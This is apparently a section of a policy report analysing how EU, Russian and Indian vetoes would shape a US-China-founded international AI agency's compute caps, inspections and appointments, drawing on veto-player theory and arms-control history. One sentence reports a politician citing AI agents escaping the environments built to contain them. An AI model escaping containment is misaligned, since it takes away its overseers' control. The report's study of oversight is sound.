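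Neither of the founders, the United States and China, currently supports binding limits, and a council with the power to set them could exist only after both had decided they wanted some. Whatever persuaded them, perhaps a serious accident, would probably also change the positions of the EU, Russia and India, though not necessarily by the same amount or in the same direction. The EU looks too strict for the founders today, but its position could end up between theirs if they moved further than it did.

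## What a European Union veto would block

If the European Union wanted something between what the United States and China want, the two founders could give it a veto without blocking any more decisions. The texts EU leaders have signed suggest that it wants stricter checks than either founder. EU law and spending plans are better evidence of what it wants, because they cost companies and governments money.

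### Stricter checks and bigger computers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model and publish a summary of its training data. They have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce their dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said in September 2026 that EU law already makes American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. She also wants global rules, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

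However, the Act lets a developer that carries out these duties train a model of any size. Its threshold of 10²⁵ is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, so a training run could be illegal under the draft and still too small for the Act's heavier duties. The Act makes the EU stricter on testing than the United States, where the equivalent scheme is voluntary, but it doesn't show what compute cap the EU would want.

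The EU loosened the Act in 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Tanner and colleagues report that the amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August. High-risk systems include those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. An agency that limits training runs would have no authority over these uses, so the delay is weak evidence of the EU's position on frontier models. Virkkunen made her remark after the EU had agreed to the delay.

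Von der Leyen moved towards stricter limits in September, then partly back. In her speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, she called for slower development of frontier AI and promised joint work with Canada and the United Kingdom on evaluating and verifying advanced models. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she cited AI agents escaping the environments built to contain them. She also said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026) point out in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that a year earlier the official line had been that European AI was essential to the continent's independence. If the Union is content to use models built elsewhere, it would lose little from a low cap.

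By 30 November von der Leyen was saying that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here". She warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress at the mercy of others. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* also reports her plan for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies could train advanced models in Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU is raising about €30 billion for them.

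A ceiling like MIRI's would prevent these sites from doing the training that von der Leyen has in mind, though they could still run existing models. In 2025 the Commission described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If those were Nvidia H100s running at a third of their top speed, a single site would perform 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours.

So in 2026 the EU gained a stronger interest in a fairly high cap, though it didn't become laxer about testing frontier models. Its preferred cap may be just above what its own companies can train, since that would hold back only the leaders. Nobody in Brussels has named a figure, and the interest could weaken if the gigafactories ran late.

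European governments also differ on what an international body should do. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, said in Dublin on 13 November that experience with the AI Act lets the EU help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has gone further and proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with common safety standards, testing requirements and a duty to report serious incidents, Hahn reports in *Kontrolle mächtiger KI-Modelle*. Philipp Hacker, a law professor whom Hahn interviewed, expects such an agency would normally have no power to enforce rules on companies directly.

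Even Wildberger's ministry said in September that stopping work was not a viable option for Europe, whose digital sovereignty depends on more development (Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*). UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, while Wildberger said Europe had to catch up on advanced models.

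The American reaction suggests that Washington's position is far from this. Calea Europeană reports that Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said the United States would not accept regulation of its companies that kept it from outpacing China. If the EU does want stricter checks than both founders, its veto would stop the agency from loosening checks but not from tightening them. The veto's effect on the compute cap is less certain.

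### One vote for 27 governments

If the EU held a veto, the Council of Ministers, made up of one minister from each national government, would decide how to use it on legally binding decisions. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council sets the EU's position before an international body makes such a decision. The Commission proposes the position, except in foreign and security policy, where the EU's foreign policy chief does. One official then presents the agreed position.

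The Council of Ministers usually needs a qualified majority, which means 55 percent of the governments (15 of the 27) representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Governments with more than 35 percent of the population can block a decision, but only if there are at least four of them. Foreign and security policy normally requires unanimity.

The voting rule would depend on the main purpose of the decision. The AI Act passed by qualified majority, largely as a law for the single market, so a cap on companies' training runs might well follow the same rule. An inspection of a military laboratory is much closer to security policy, and the AI Act exempts military systems. A government that wanted to keep its veto could argue that the whole agency is a matter of security. It would have a reasonable case, because the purpose of the MIRI draft is to prevent a catastrophe.

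The EU's voting rule matters because the EU, like the fifteen-seat council, would be a collective veto player. Tsebelis shows that the room for change shrinks as the required majority rises. When members decide several issues together, a simple majority can nearly always agree on some change, but a qualified majority may find none. When their positions fall on a single scale, the outcome depends on the pivot, the member whose vote completes the required majority.

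In the earlier example, the United States wants a compute cap of 26 and China wants 24. Suppose that 14 EU governments want 25, six want 26, five want 24, and two outliers want 28 and 22. If all 27 have equal populations, a qualified majority requires 18 governments. Counting from either end of the scale, the eighteenth government wants 25. The table shows which caps the agency's council could adopt under each of the EU's voting rules.

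| How the EU decides its vote | Room if the cap is now 29 | Room if the cap is now 27 | Room if the cap is now 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU has no veto | 23 to 29 | 25 to 27 | 23 to 25 |
| Qualified majority | 23 to 29 | 25 to 27 | 23 to 25 |
| Unanimity | 27 to 29 | None | None |

If the EU decides by qualified majority, its veto blocks nothing that the founders' vetoes don't already block. If it requires unanimity, every member government holds a veto, but the two outliers cause all the added delay because the other 25 want something within the founders' range. A single newcomer at 28 or 22 slowed either tightening or loosening, but an EU that requires unanimity can slow both because it can have a government beyond each end of that range.

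Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, calculates how the voting threshold in a 25-member Council of Ministers changes the share of vote combinations that would pass a motion, the same measure Hosli and colleagues use. Under the Treaty of Nice, the share was 3.6 percent. A reform that a European convention proposed in 2003 would have raised it to 22.5 percent. In 2004 the governments agreed on the 55 and 65 percent thresholds that apply today, which put the share at 10.1 percent. Under unanimity, only one of roughly 33.5 million combinations would pass a motion.

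Tsebelis usually rejects such counts because they ignore what governments want, and he used them here only because nobody yet knew how the new members would vote. If the 27 governments nearly agreed about AI, even a high threshold would block little. He also argues that when two bodies must agree on a law, raising the threshold in one of them shifts power towards it. An EU that found it hard to approve an agreement could therefore get better terms from the founders.

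All this assumes that the agency needs the EU's consent. But under the MIRI draft, the technical body's decisions presumably stand if no member vetoes them. For these decisions, a high voting threshold inside the EU would make a veto less likely. If the EU needed unanimity to object, any one of its 27 governments could prevent a veto. The AI Act has a similar rule for the 10²⁵ threshold, which the Commission may change itself unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council of Ministers objects in time. Founders worried about European delays could ask for the same kind of rule in the agency.

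### Why governments seldom block

The unanimity row in the table shows the worst case, in which a government refuses everything it likes less than the present rule. Ministers in Brussels rarely do this. *Why Don’t Veto Players Use Their Power?* (König and Junge, 2009) compares what the theory predicts with what governments did on 48 contested Commission proposals, drawn from a study covering 1999 to 2001.

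For that study, experts placed each of the 15 governments of the time on a scale from 0 to 100 for every disputed issue, and rated how much each government cared about it. König and Junge left out 18 proposals for which nobody could locate the status quo, and statistically estimated some other missing positions. They then used the positions and ratings to predict each government's vote with Tsebelis's model, and checked the predictions against the minutes of the meetings.

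The model predicted 176 votes against out of 720, but the minutes recorded 14 out of 719, and all 48 proposals passed. Sixteen of the proposals needed unanimity, so a single vote against any of them would have blocked it. The model predicted 47 votes against on those sixteen, and there were none.

König and Junge attribute part of this to the Commission, which seems to choose proposals that most governments will like. Among the positions that the experts could place, about two-thirds favoured more European integration than the existing rule, and fewer than a tenth favoured less. But some governments did prefer the status quo, and König and Junge point to logrolling as an explanation for these cases, with governments trading support on one proposal for support on another.

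To test this, they combined each proposal with up to nine others from the same policy field or the same year, drawing 1,000 random combinations of each size, and calculated whether each government would prefer the whole bundle to the status quo. Predicted support rose quickly after only a few proposals were linked. When they repeated this with random, invented preferences, support stayed about the same however many proposals were linked, so bundle size alone doesn't explain the agreement. Economic and financial affairs was one of the two fields where the model predicted the most agreement, and no government voted against any proposal there. There were also no votes against in justice and home affairs, even though the model predicted the least agreement there, but the sample had only two proposals in that field.

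The simulation shows that governments could have made beneficial trades, but not that they did. A habit of consensus could have produced the same votes, although König and Junge think a strong consensus norm would not have left differences between procedures. The data also omit ideas that the Commission dropped because one government would never accept them. Hidden vetoes of this kind also make the Security Council's record hard to interpret.

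Logrolling would probably also occur when the EU decides its own vote. Its 27 governments already bargain over farm payments, budgets and sanctions, so the others could compensate a government that disliked a new compute cap. If they did, the unanimity row in the table would overstate the danger, though other governments would have to give something up. A reluctant government can also abstain, which doesn't block a decision under unanimity.

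It would carry over much less well to the agency's own council. A council of three or five members that decides a few closely related questions has little to trade, and the same members may care about all of those questions. The agency would also have nothing like the Commission, which knows the governments well and can hold back a proposal that would divide them. Its Director-General would propose limits for safety reasons, and might have to do so when European governments were least united. The council might also have too little time to reach agreement. König and Junge note that EU legislation sometimes takes more than a year, and an emergency cut under the MIRI draft lapses after thirty days.

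Governments do use their vetoes when their own standing is at stake. The 2003 reform needed every government's agreement, and Tsebelis describes how Poland and Spain stopped it at the Rome summit. The Treaty of Nice gave both countries far more votes than their populations justified, an advantage no population-based system could give them. Their veto delayed the reform and moved it about halfway back towards the old rules.

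### Four decisions

A cut in the compute cap would divide the EU more than any other decision. A qualified majority would probably support a cut that still left European companies room to train, because it would mostly hold back American and Chinese developers. If the cut took the cap below what the gigafactories could usefully do, the German ministry's objection to stopping work would apply, and the EU's veto could block the cut. Germany could block it alone under unanimity, but under qualified majority voting it would need at least three allies, even with nearly a fifth of the EU's population. An emergency cut is the most vulnerable to a veto, because the EU would have only thirty days to approve it.

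The veto is most likely to block a proposal to raise the cap. Neither founder currently favours binding limits, so both might one day want to relax a cap they had agreed to, particularly if they thought a third country was catching up. Germany and Spain, whose leaders signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, together have nearly 30 percent of the EU's population. With a few of the other six EU signatories, they would be close to the 35 percent that can block a qualified majority. But signing the call was easy, and a German government that wanted to fill its new computing centres might vote to raise the cap. If the EU required unanimity, one determined government could keep the cap where it was.

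Whether the EU would block an inspection depends on whose building the inspectors want to enter. The EU has asked for verification, so it would have little reason to block an inspection in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. The same goes for a civilian data centre in Europe, where the host government could be outvoted. A European military laboratory is different because EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If the agency needed the EU's unanimous consent, the host government could refuse alone. France, which has nuclear weapons and voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command, seems the most likely to do so. If inspections went ahead unless the EU objected, France would first have to persuade the other 26 governments to object.

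Candidates to head the agency are harder to place on a single scale, because governments care about nationality as well as strictness. A European veto would probably affect who got the job more than whether anyone did. A member that wants active oversight would prefer almost any competent candidate to a vacancy, since under the MIRI draft only the Director-General can order an emergency cut. A member that wants weak limits could tolerate a vacancy for longer. The EU would therefore be poorly placed to hold out, unless its governments were still arguing about which of them should supply the candidate.

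## What Russian and Indian vetoes would block

A European veto would mainly stop the agency from loosening its checks. A Russian veto would most threaten inspections, because Russian officials object to anyone outside Russia controlling Russian systems. An Indian veto would most threaten a cap that left the American and Chinese lead in place, because India objects to rules that keep the leading countries ahead.

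### Russia and the foreign "button"

On 26 November 2026, President Vladimir Putin told an AI conference that Russia would keep building its own "sovereign" foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he warned against a situation that Russia had "already experienced", in which somebody abroad presses a button and everything stops working. He also opposed excessive bans and said the technology was impossible to block.

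The worry that foreigners could shut off a country's technology has a real basis. The United States and its allies have barred the sale of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many Western software companies left the country. An AI agency that could close a data centre would have a similar power, and under the MIRI draft an American official would help decide when to use it.

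Russian diplomats make a related complaint about monopoly. Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, said in July that AI should serve all countries and not a narrow circle of states and corporations. On 24 November, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on these lines by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Kommersant reports that the draft treats the UN as the main forum for AI and calls for wider access for developing countries, but excludes military uses. China and India voted for it. By Vedomosti's count, 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in 2024, so either the Russian text or its sponsor put many governments off.

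The most useful guide to what Russia would veto is a September speech to the Security Council by Alexander Repkin, its deputy UN envoy. He accepted that humans should control AI systems, but said each state decides for itself how. His examples were making systems more reliable, restricting target types, limiting how long and over what area a system operates, and being able to switch it off. A government can do all of these without foreign inspection. He also wanted any international dialogue to include all states and work by consensus, and he objected to closed summits on military AI that leave out most developing countries. A council of two would be more closed than any of those summits, so Russia would have reason to demand a seat.

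### Why China's veto might already cover Russia's

Russia's view of what an international body should be could easily fall between those of the founders, which are far apart. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation limited to sharing good practice, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and ways to respond to cross-border emergencies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Russia wants states to meet under the UN but to decide at home how humans control AI systems, which is more than Kratsios offered and probably less than Fu asked for.

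Russia also has little to lose from a compute cap. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the largest machines, and Russia and all other countries have the rest. If a cap were high enough to matter to the two leaders, Russia might not reach it for years.

The history of inspections supports this reading. It suggests that China is the founder more reluctant to be inspected, and that Russia might accept any inspections that China would accept. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors kept a permanent post at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors kept one outside a rocket plant in Utah. The New START treaty of 2010 let each side inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. China has never accepted anything like this from the United States. In the 1996 talks on a nuclear test ban, it held out until the others agreed that an on-site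 inspection would need 30 votes in a council of 51, instead of a simple majority.

### Why Russia might lie beyond both founders

More recent evidence points the other way. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, while China abstained. China was prepared to let this monitoring of another country continue, but Russia was not.

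The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026 shows most closely how Russia behaves when it holds a veto over an AI rule. Magnus Løvold of the campaign group Lex International followed the drafting. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding treaty by 2028, and that both Russia and the United States spent the week weakening the text. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which did not have to be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three both had been removed, and the conference later adopted "elaborate" in place of "negotiate".

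The United States could have prevented a binding treaty without Russia's help, but the last change of wording may have been Russia's doing. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of reporting by The Guardian, cites diplomats who said that the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks. It also lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. If both accounts are right, the United States and China could have accepted the two o'clock text, and Russia alone removed part of it.

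That loss is small and may be smaller than it looks, because a government that expects Russia to refuse can sound generous without having to act on it. The same summary lists European states among the supporters of a new protocol but Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding one, so "openness" covered a wide range of views. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia, like the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons, wants fewer limits on building them.

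The founders' position on military AI is also unclear. Bessent said Trump and Xi want a human involved in every major military operation, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this claim appears in no written statement from the talks. Russia could accept a principle that loose, and the disagreement would begin when somebody proposed to check compliance. Russia's UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI. A training limit that exempted armies would be easy to evade, because the same computers can train both military and civilian models.

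The difference between these readings matters most for inspections. Suppose inspections run on a scale from 0, where no foreigner enters a data centre, to 10, where foreign inspectors stay there permanently, as in the MIRI draft. Suppose also that the founders have become convinced they need an agency, and that the United States now wants 6 and China 4. Because there are no inspections at present, China will accept anything up to 8 and the United States anything on the scale, so they can agree on any level up to 8. A Russian veto would change nothing if Russia wanted 5, but if Russia wanted 1, it would refuse anything above 2 and cut the range the founders could agree on by three-quarters.

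A veto over individual inspections would do more harm than a veto over the inspection rules, because a member could use it to stop an inspection, however strict the rules are. If a member blocks a change to a rule, the old rule stays in force and may still be fairly strict.

### Russia and the four decisions

These statements were not about a compute cap, so Russia's likely votes on one have to be inferred from its interests. Lowering the cap would hurt Russia less than it would hurt either founder, as long as Russian companies could still train their models. Those companies could reach the MIRI ceiling even with a limited supply of chips, since two thousand Nvidia H100s running at a third of their top speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seventeen days. Russia would probably accept a lower cap that was still above its own largest training runs and refuse one below them. Its veto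 might therefore matter only for low caps, around the MIRI figure.

Russia might be more open to an emergency cut than Putin's dislike of bans implies. In the same speech, he said that specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. A government that fears such attacks has some reason to accept a pause after a serious one. But Repkin told the Security Council that treating AI purely as a source of risk was counterproductive, and Russia could do nothing and let the cut lapse after thirty days.

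Raising the cap would help the United States and China first, because Russia has too few chips to take advantage of it. If Russia considered only its own interest in the cap, it should resist, much as the EU might. But China could be the one asking for the increase, and Russia has depended heavily on China since the sanctions began. Refusing would then hurt Russia outside the agency. The evidence is least helpful for predicting this decision, so the founders would be unwise to count on either answer.

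Of the measures both founders want, inspections look most likely to be blocked by a Russian veto. Russia would have no obvious reason to oppose an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in China by itself. Russia would have more reason to oppose inspecting a data centre on its own territory, particularly one that also serves the armed forces, or one in Belarus or North Korea, which co-sponsored the Russian resolution. It would probably ask for inspectors from countries it regards as friendly, or for equal access to American sites, which has a precedent in the old arms treaties.

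A veto can block an appointment as it can an inspection, and the post then stays vacant. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose 57 members decide by consensus, had planned for Estonia to chair it in 2024. Russia refused, and Malta stepped in at the last minute. In an AI agency, Russia would probably also veto a Director-General from a NATO country, even one China was willing to accept. The agency would still get a head, perhaps late, though an empty post would suit Russia if it disliked the agency's work.

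So the founders could probably absorb a Russian veto over the cap, except near the level that Russian developers can reach, but probably not one over inspections or military systems. This conclusion would change most if Moscow agreed to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres on the terms that Washington and Beijing accepted for theirs. China's position would then cover most of Russia's, and the disputes in Geneva would concern a subject that the founders might leave out of the agency anyway.

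### India and the capability gap

India has said much less about security than Russia has and much more about access. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in an Indian newspaper, says the government has consistently argued that AI governance must not become a device for "freezing the capability gap". The columnist fears that US-China talks on stability could turn into an effort to write rules for everyone else, and wants India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the terms alone and present them to the world as fact.

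The Indian government's own documents are similar in spirit to the newspaper column, which isn't itself government policy. The guidelines that India's electronics ministry published in November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their principles and conclude that the country doesn't need a separate AI law for now. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi included national sovereignty and wide access among his principles for AI. None of this mentions a ceiling on training.

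India is also buying computers. Its IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that the government approved in 2024 with a budget of a little over a billion dollars, rents chips to Indian researchers and companies at subsidised prices. By late 2025 it had secured more than 38,000 chips. They are of several types and are spread across different companies' data centres, so nobody could use them all for one model. But if a tenth of them matched the H100, that tenth could reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about nine days. The ceiling would therefore limit India's plans almost as soon as it took effect. The draft's monitoring would cover nearly every site in the programme, because it starts at the equivalent of sixteen H100s.

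The United States has already tried something like a quota on India. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips freely and capped imports by most other countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, and India has since joined the American-led Pax Silica. India now has better access to American technology than China does. An Indian government might hesitate to risk that access by voting against the United States in an agency.

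### The treaty India refused to sign

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that had built and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, including China, which held its first test in 1964. Every other member permanently gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

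India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats argued during the negotiations that the treaty bound the countries without nuclear weapons and left the others free to build more. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister soon afterwards, called this "nuclear apartheid" in a 1998 article in Foreign Affairs, a few months after India had tested nuclear weapons. India also refused to sign partly because of China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and would have been allowed to keep its bombs while India did without.

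In 1996, India blocked a treaty banning nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The United States, China and the three other nuclear powers supported the finished text. India objected that it set no timetable for disarmament and would let countries with advanced laboratories go on improving their weapons without explosions. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and India, the United States and China are among those that haven't.

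This is the closest precedent for an Indian veto alongside American and Chinese ones, and India used its veto against something that the United States and China had both accepted. India supported a test ban in principle and had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954. On a single scale from unlimited testing to none, India's position would have been close to that of the ban's other supporters. But it refused a ban that left the existing powers ahead.

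India's later conduct supports a milder reading, that it mainly minded being excluded. In 2008, at America's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual conditions. India still hadn't signed the treaty, but it could now buy reactors and fuel, and its complaints became much quieter. If so, a seat with a veto on an AI council might remove much of India's reason to use the veto.

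China would have to agree to India's seat, since the MIRI council decides by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also decides by consensus, and China blocked India's 2016 application to join on the ground that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Whether a cap would freeze the lead

By itself, a uniform cap on new training runs stops the leaders and lets others catch up to the same level. Whether India would see it that way depends on what happens to existing models. The leading American and Chinese companies have trained models with much more than 10²⁴ operations. If they could keep using those models after the cap took effect, the date of the agreement would work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, because only countries that had already passed the cap would ever have models above it.

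Inspection would add to the resemblance. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors could refuse the larger permitted training runs in India, but India could not refuse such runs in the United States or China, even if it had joined the council.

An Indian veto might then block a cap that India itself wants, unless the proposal also includes some access to chips and models. Suppose the council votes on a package with two parts, the strictness of the cap and other countries' access to chips and models. The United States wants (3, 0), meaning a cap of strictness 3 and no guaranteed access, and China wants (5, 0). India wants (4, 6), which is a cap halfway between theirs and far more access. At present there is no cap and some access, at (0, 2). If the founders propose (4, 0), India is 6 steps from the proposal and about 5.7 from the present rule, so it refuses. If they propose (4,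 0.5), India is 5.5 steps away and accepts, and both founders are still much better off than under the present rule.

If the council voted on the two parts separately, India would approve the cap and refuse the cut in access. The founders would get their cap but would have to leave access at 2. Neither version stops the tightening, so India's position on access would require a larger concession from the founders but would not block the cap. With larger numbers, the concession would grow.

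The example assumes that the founders agree about access, but China says they don't. At the Security Council, Fu Cong accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly, and China founded WAICO partly to share technology with poorer countries. If China truly wanted access of 6 in the example, India would be less than one step from the line between the founders, and its veto would hardly matter. The Tribune's columnist is sceptical and thinks Beijing is happy to take the high ground in speeches while "conceding nothing on capability". China does give away strong models whose weights anyone can download, but it hasn't offered to give up a lead over India, and it is hard to imagine it doing so in a field with military uses.

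### India and the four decisions

We can again only infer how India would vote on a particular cap. It would probably accept a cut that applied to everybody and covered models already in use, and resist one that let the founders keep what they had. The MIRI ceiling is low enough to hold back India's own programme, so India might ask for something in return for accepting even an equal cut. Its best chance of getting a concession would come when an emergency cut was about to lapse, because the founders would then need its consent within days.

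The EU and Russia might resist a proposal to raise the cap because the leaders would gain first. India would also gain later than the leaders, but if American and Chinese models above the cap were still running, a higher cap would be India's only lawful way to match them. India would then be likely to vote yes, so its veto would be unlikely to hinder the founders. If those models were no longer running, India's interest would be closer to the EU's, and it might prefer to keep the leaders where they were.

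India's approach to nuclear inspections is a fairly close guide to how it would treat inspections of data centres. As part of the bargain that led to the 2008 exemption, India decided which of its reactors were civilian and which were military, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the civilian ones. It would probably propose the same for data centres, with inspectors from an international staff. India would find it much harder to let Chinese officials into its laboratories, since soldiers of the two countries killed one another on their border in 2020. If the founders insisted on using their own inspectors, India would have a strong reason to veto inspections on its territory or to stay out of the agreement. It might agree to more inspection than Russia would if an international staff did the work.

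India's veto would matter least in the choice of the agency's head. India would surely object to a Chinese Director-General, but the United States would probably do so first, and China would probably object to an American. That would leave candidates from third countries, most of whom India would be comfortable with. A well-qualified Pakistani would be the main exception, since Pakistan is close to China and the United States might have no particular reason to object.

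India therefore looks absorbable on the cap as a safety measure, but outside the founders' range on who benefits from it. India's 1996 veto of the test ban is the best reason to take its objection over benefits seriously, and the quieter years after 2008 are the best reason to think the founders could meet that objection with fairly small concessions. The verdict depends most on whether India would accept a ceiling on new training if the ceiling also applied to the founders' existing models. If it would, its objection is to the inequality, which the founders could remove by changing the rule. If India rejected even that, it would be defending its freedom to build, and its veto would block the cap itself.

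## How an absorbed veto can start to bind

The case for symbolic vetoes depends on members' positions staying fixed and on members approving any change they prefer to the status quo. No treaty can guarantee either. If either fails, a veto that has had no effect for years can start to bind, blocking changes the founders would otherwise have made.

### When the founders come to agree

In the compute cap example, the United States wants a cap of 26, China wants 24, and they absorb a newcomer that wants 25. Suppose the present cap is 24.5. The United States wants to raise it and China wants to lower it, so they can't agree on a change for the newcomer to veto.

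Then a serious accident changes both founders' minds. The United States now wants 23 and China wants 23.5, so they could agree on any cap from 22.5 to the present 24.5. But the newcomer still wants 25, so it vetoes every cut. Its veto now binds because both founders want a lower cap than it does.

The accident might also make the newcomer more cautious. The table shows how far it would have to move.

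| Newcomer's ideal cap after the accident | Room for change if the cap is now 24.5 |
|---|---|
| No newcomer | 22.5 to 24.5 |
| 25 | None |
| 24.25 | 24 to 24.5 |
| 24 | 23.5 to 24.5 |
| 23.5 | 22.5 to 24.5 |

The newcomer's veto becomes harmless again only if the newcomer moves all the way to 23.5, the laxer founder's current position. At 24, the veto halves the range and denies the United States a cap of 23 that China would have accepted.

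A newcomer's veto can make no difference while the founders disagree, then block them when they finally want to act together. How likely this is depends on whether the same events persuade everyone. A public disaster probably would. A frightening test result inside an American or Chinese laboratory might not, because the founders would know more about it than the newcomer. Sharing the result would be an easy way to bring the newcomer's position closer to theirs.

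The founders would also have a partial remedy. A cap is only an upper limit, so the United States and China could hold their own developers to 23 without the newcomer's consent. The newcomer's veto would then protect only training outside the two countries, up to 24.5, and the two countries together have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. This remedy wouldn't help if the founders wanted to raise the cap or inspect a site on the newcomer's territory.

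A newcomer can also leave the core by itself, usually because its government changes. Hungary shows how quickly a country's position can shift, although it moved towards agreement. In June 2026, after Viktor Orbán had left office as prime minister, Hungary dropped its last veto on a €6.6 billion EU defence package for Ukraine (Zavadska 2026, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*).

Orbán's departure then exposed other objections. ENIKOS' *ΕΕ: Χωρίς το «άλλοθι» Όρμπαν, οι ευρωπαϊκές πρωτεύουσες εκτίθενται* (2026), a Greek news report from July, names Greece and Austria among the countries blocking a further round of sanctions on Russia, and describes Orbán as the alibi they had lost. While Hungary was refusing, nobody could be sure how many other governments would have refused too.

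The same thing could happen with two lax newcomers on an AI council, one that prefers a cap of 28 and one that prefers 27. If the current cap is 29, the first refuses anything below 27, so the second never has to object. If the first leaves or changes its mind, the founders can lower the cap to 25 but no further, because the second refuses anything below that. Without either newcomer, they could have lowered it to 23.

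EU governments can sometimes get around a reluctant member by letting it stay out. *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe's Ukraine funding headache remains* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that several populist prime ministers want to opt out of a €45 billion loan. Opt-outs work for funding because the other countries can cover the missing share. They wouldn't work for an AI agency's compute cap, because the exempt country could train the models that the cap is meant to prevent.

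### When another government takes the seat

In a more drastic example, one of the Security Council's vetoes passed to a hostile government. The government in Taiwan held China's seat until 25 October 1971, when the UN General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative. The United States voted against, because it wanted Taiwan to keep a place in the Assembly. No permanent member could veto the decision, and nobody had to amend the UN Charter, which still names the "Republic of China" as a permanent member.

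The Republic of China (Taiwan), an American ally, held China's seat on the Security Council for about 26 years. In that time it blocked only one draft that neither superpower had vetoed, the one on Mongolia's membership. The People's Republic of China, which took over the seat in 1971, had no diplomatic relations with the United States and had fought the Soviet Union on their border two years earlier. Within a year it kept out Bangladesh, which both superpowers wanted to admit. Taiwan had no alliance with Pakistan to protect, so it would have had little reason to block Bangladesh. It would certainly not have cast the vetoes of 1997 and 1999, which punished two countries for their ties with Taiwan.

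Still, those three are the only drafts since 1971 that China alone has stopped. So even a complete change in who held the seat led to few extra vetoes, though the count leaves out hidden vetoes.

An AI treaty would also give vetoes to states, which would keep them when their governments changed. Scher and colleagues think their agreement might have to last for decades. Estimates of where the European Union, Russia and India stand today are weak evidence of where their governments would stand in 2050, and the founders' governments could change just as much.

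### The fear of being locked in

Even when every member wants a change today, some may vote against it because they expect to want it reversed later. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) gives three conditions for this problem, and an AI council would meet all of them. A change needs the consent of several veto players, the policy they adopt becomes the default for the next round, and events keep changing what they want.

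*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) uses public spending to illustrate the problem. In a recession, both conservatives and liberals may want the government to spend more. But conservatives may refuse, because they fear that liberals will veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. In a boom, liberals may refuse cuts because they fear that conservatives will veto a return to higher spending in the next recession.

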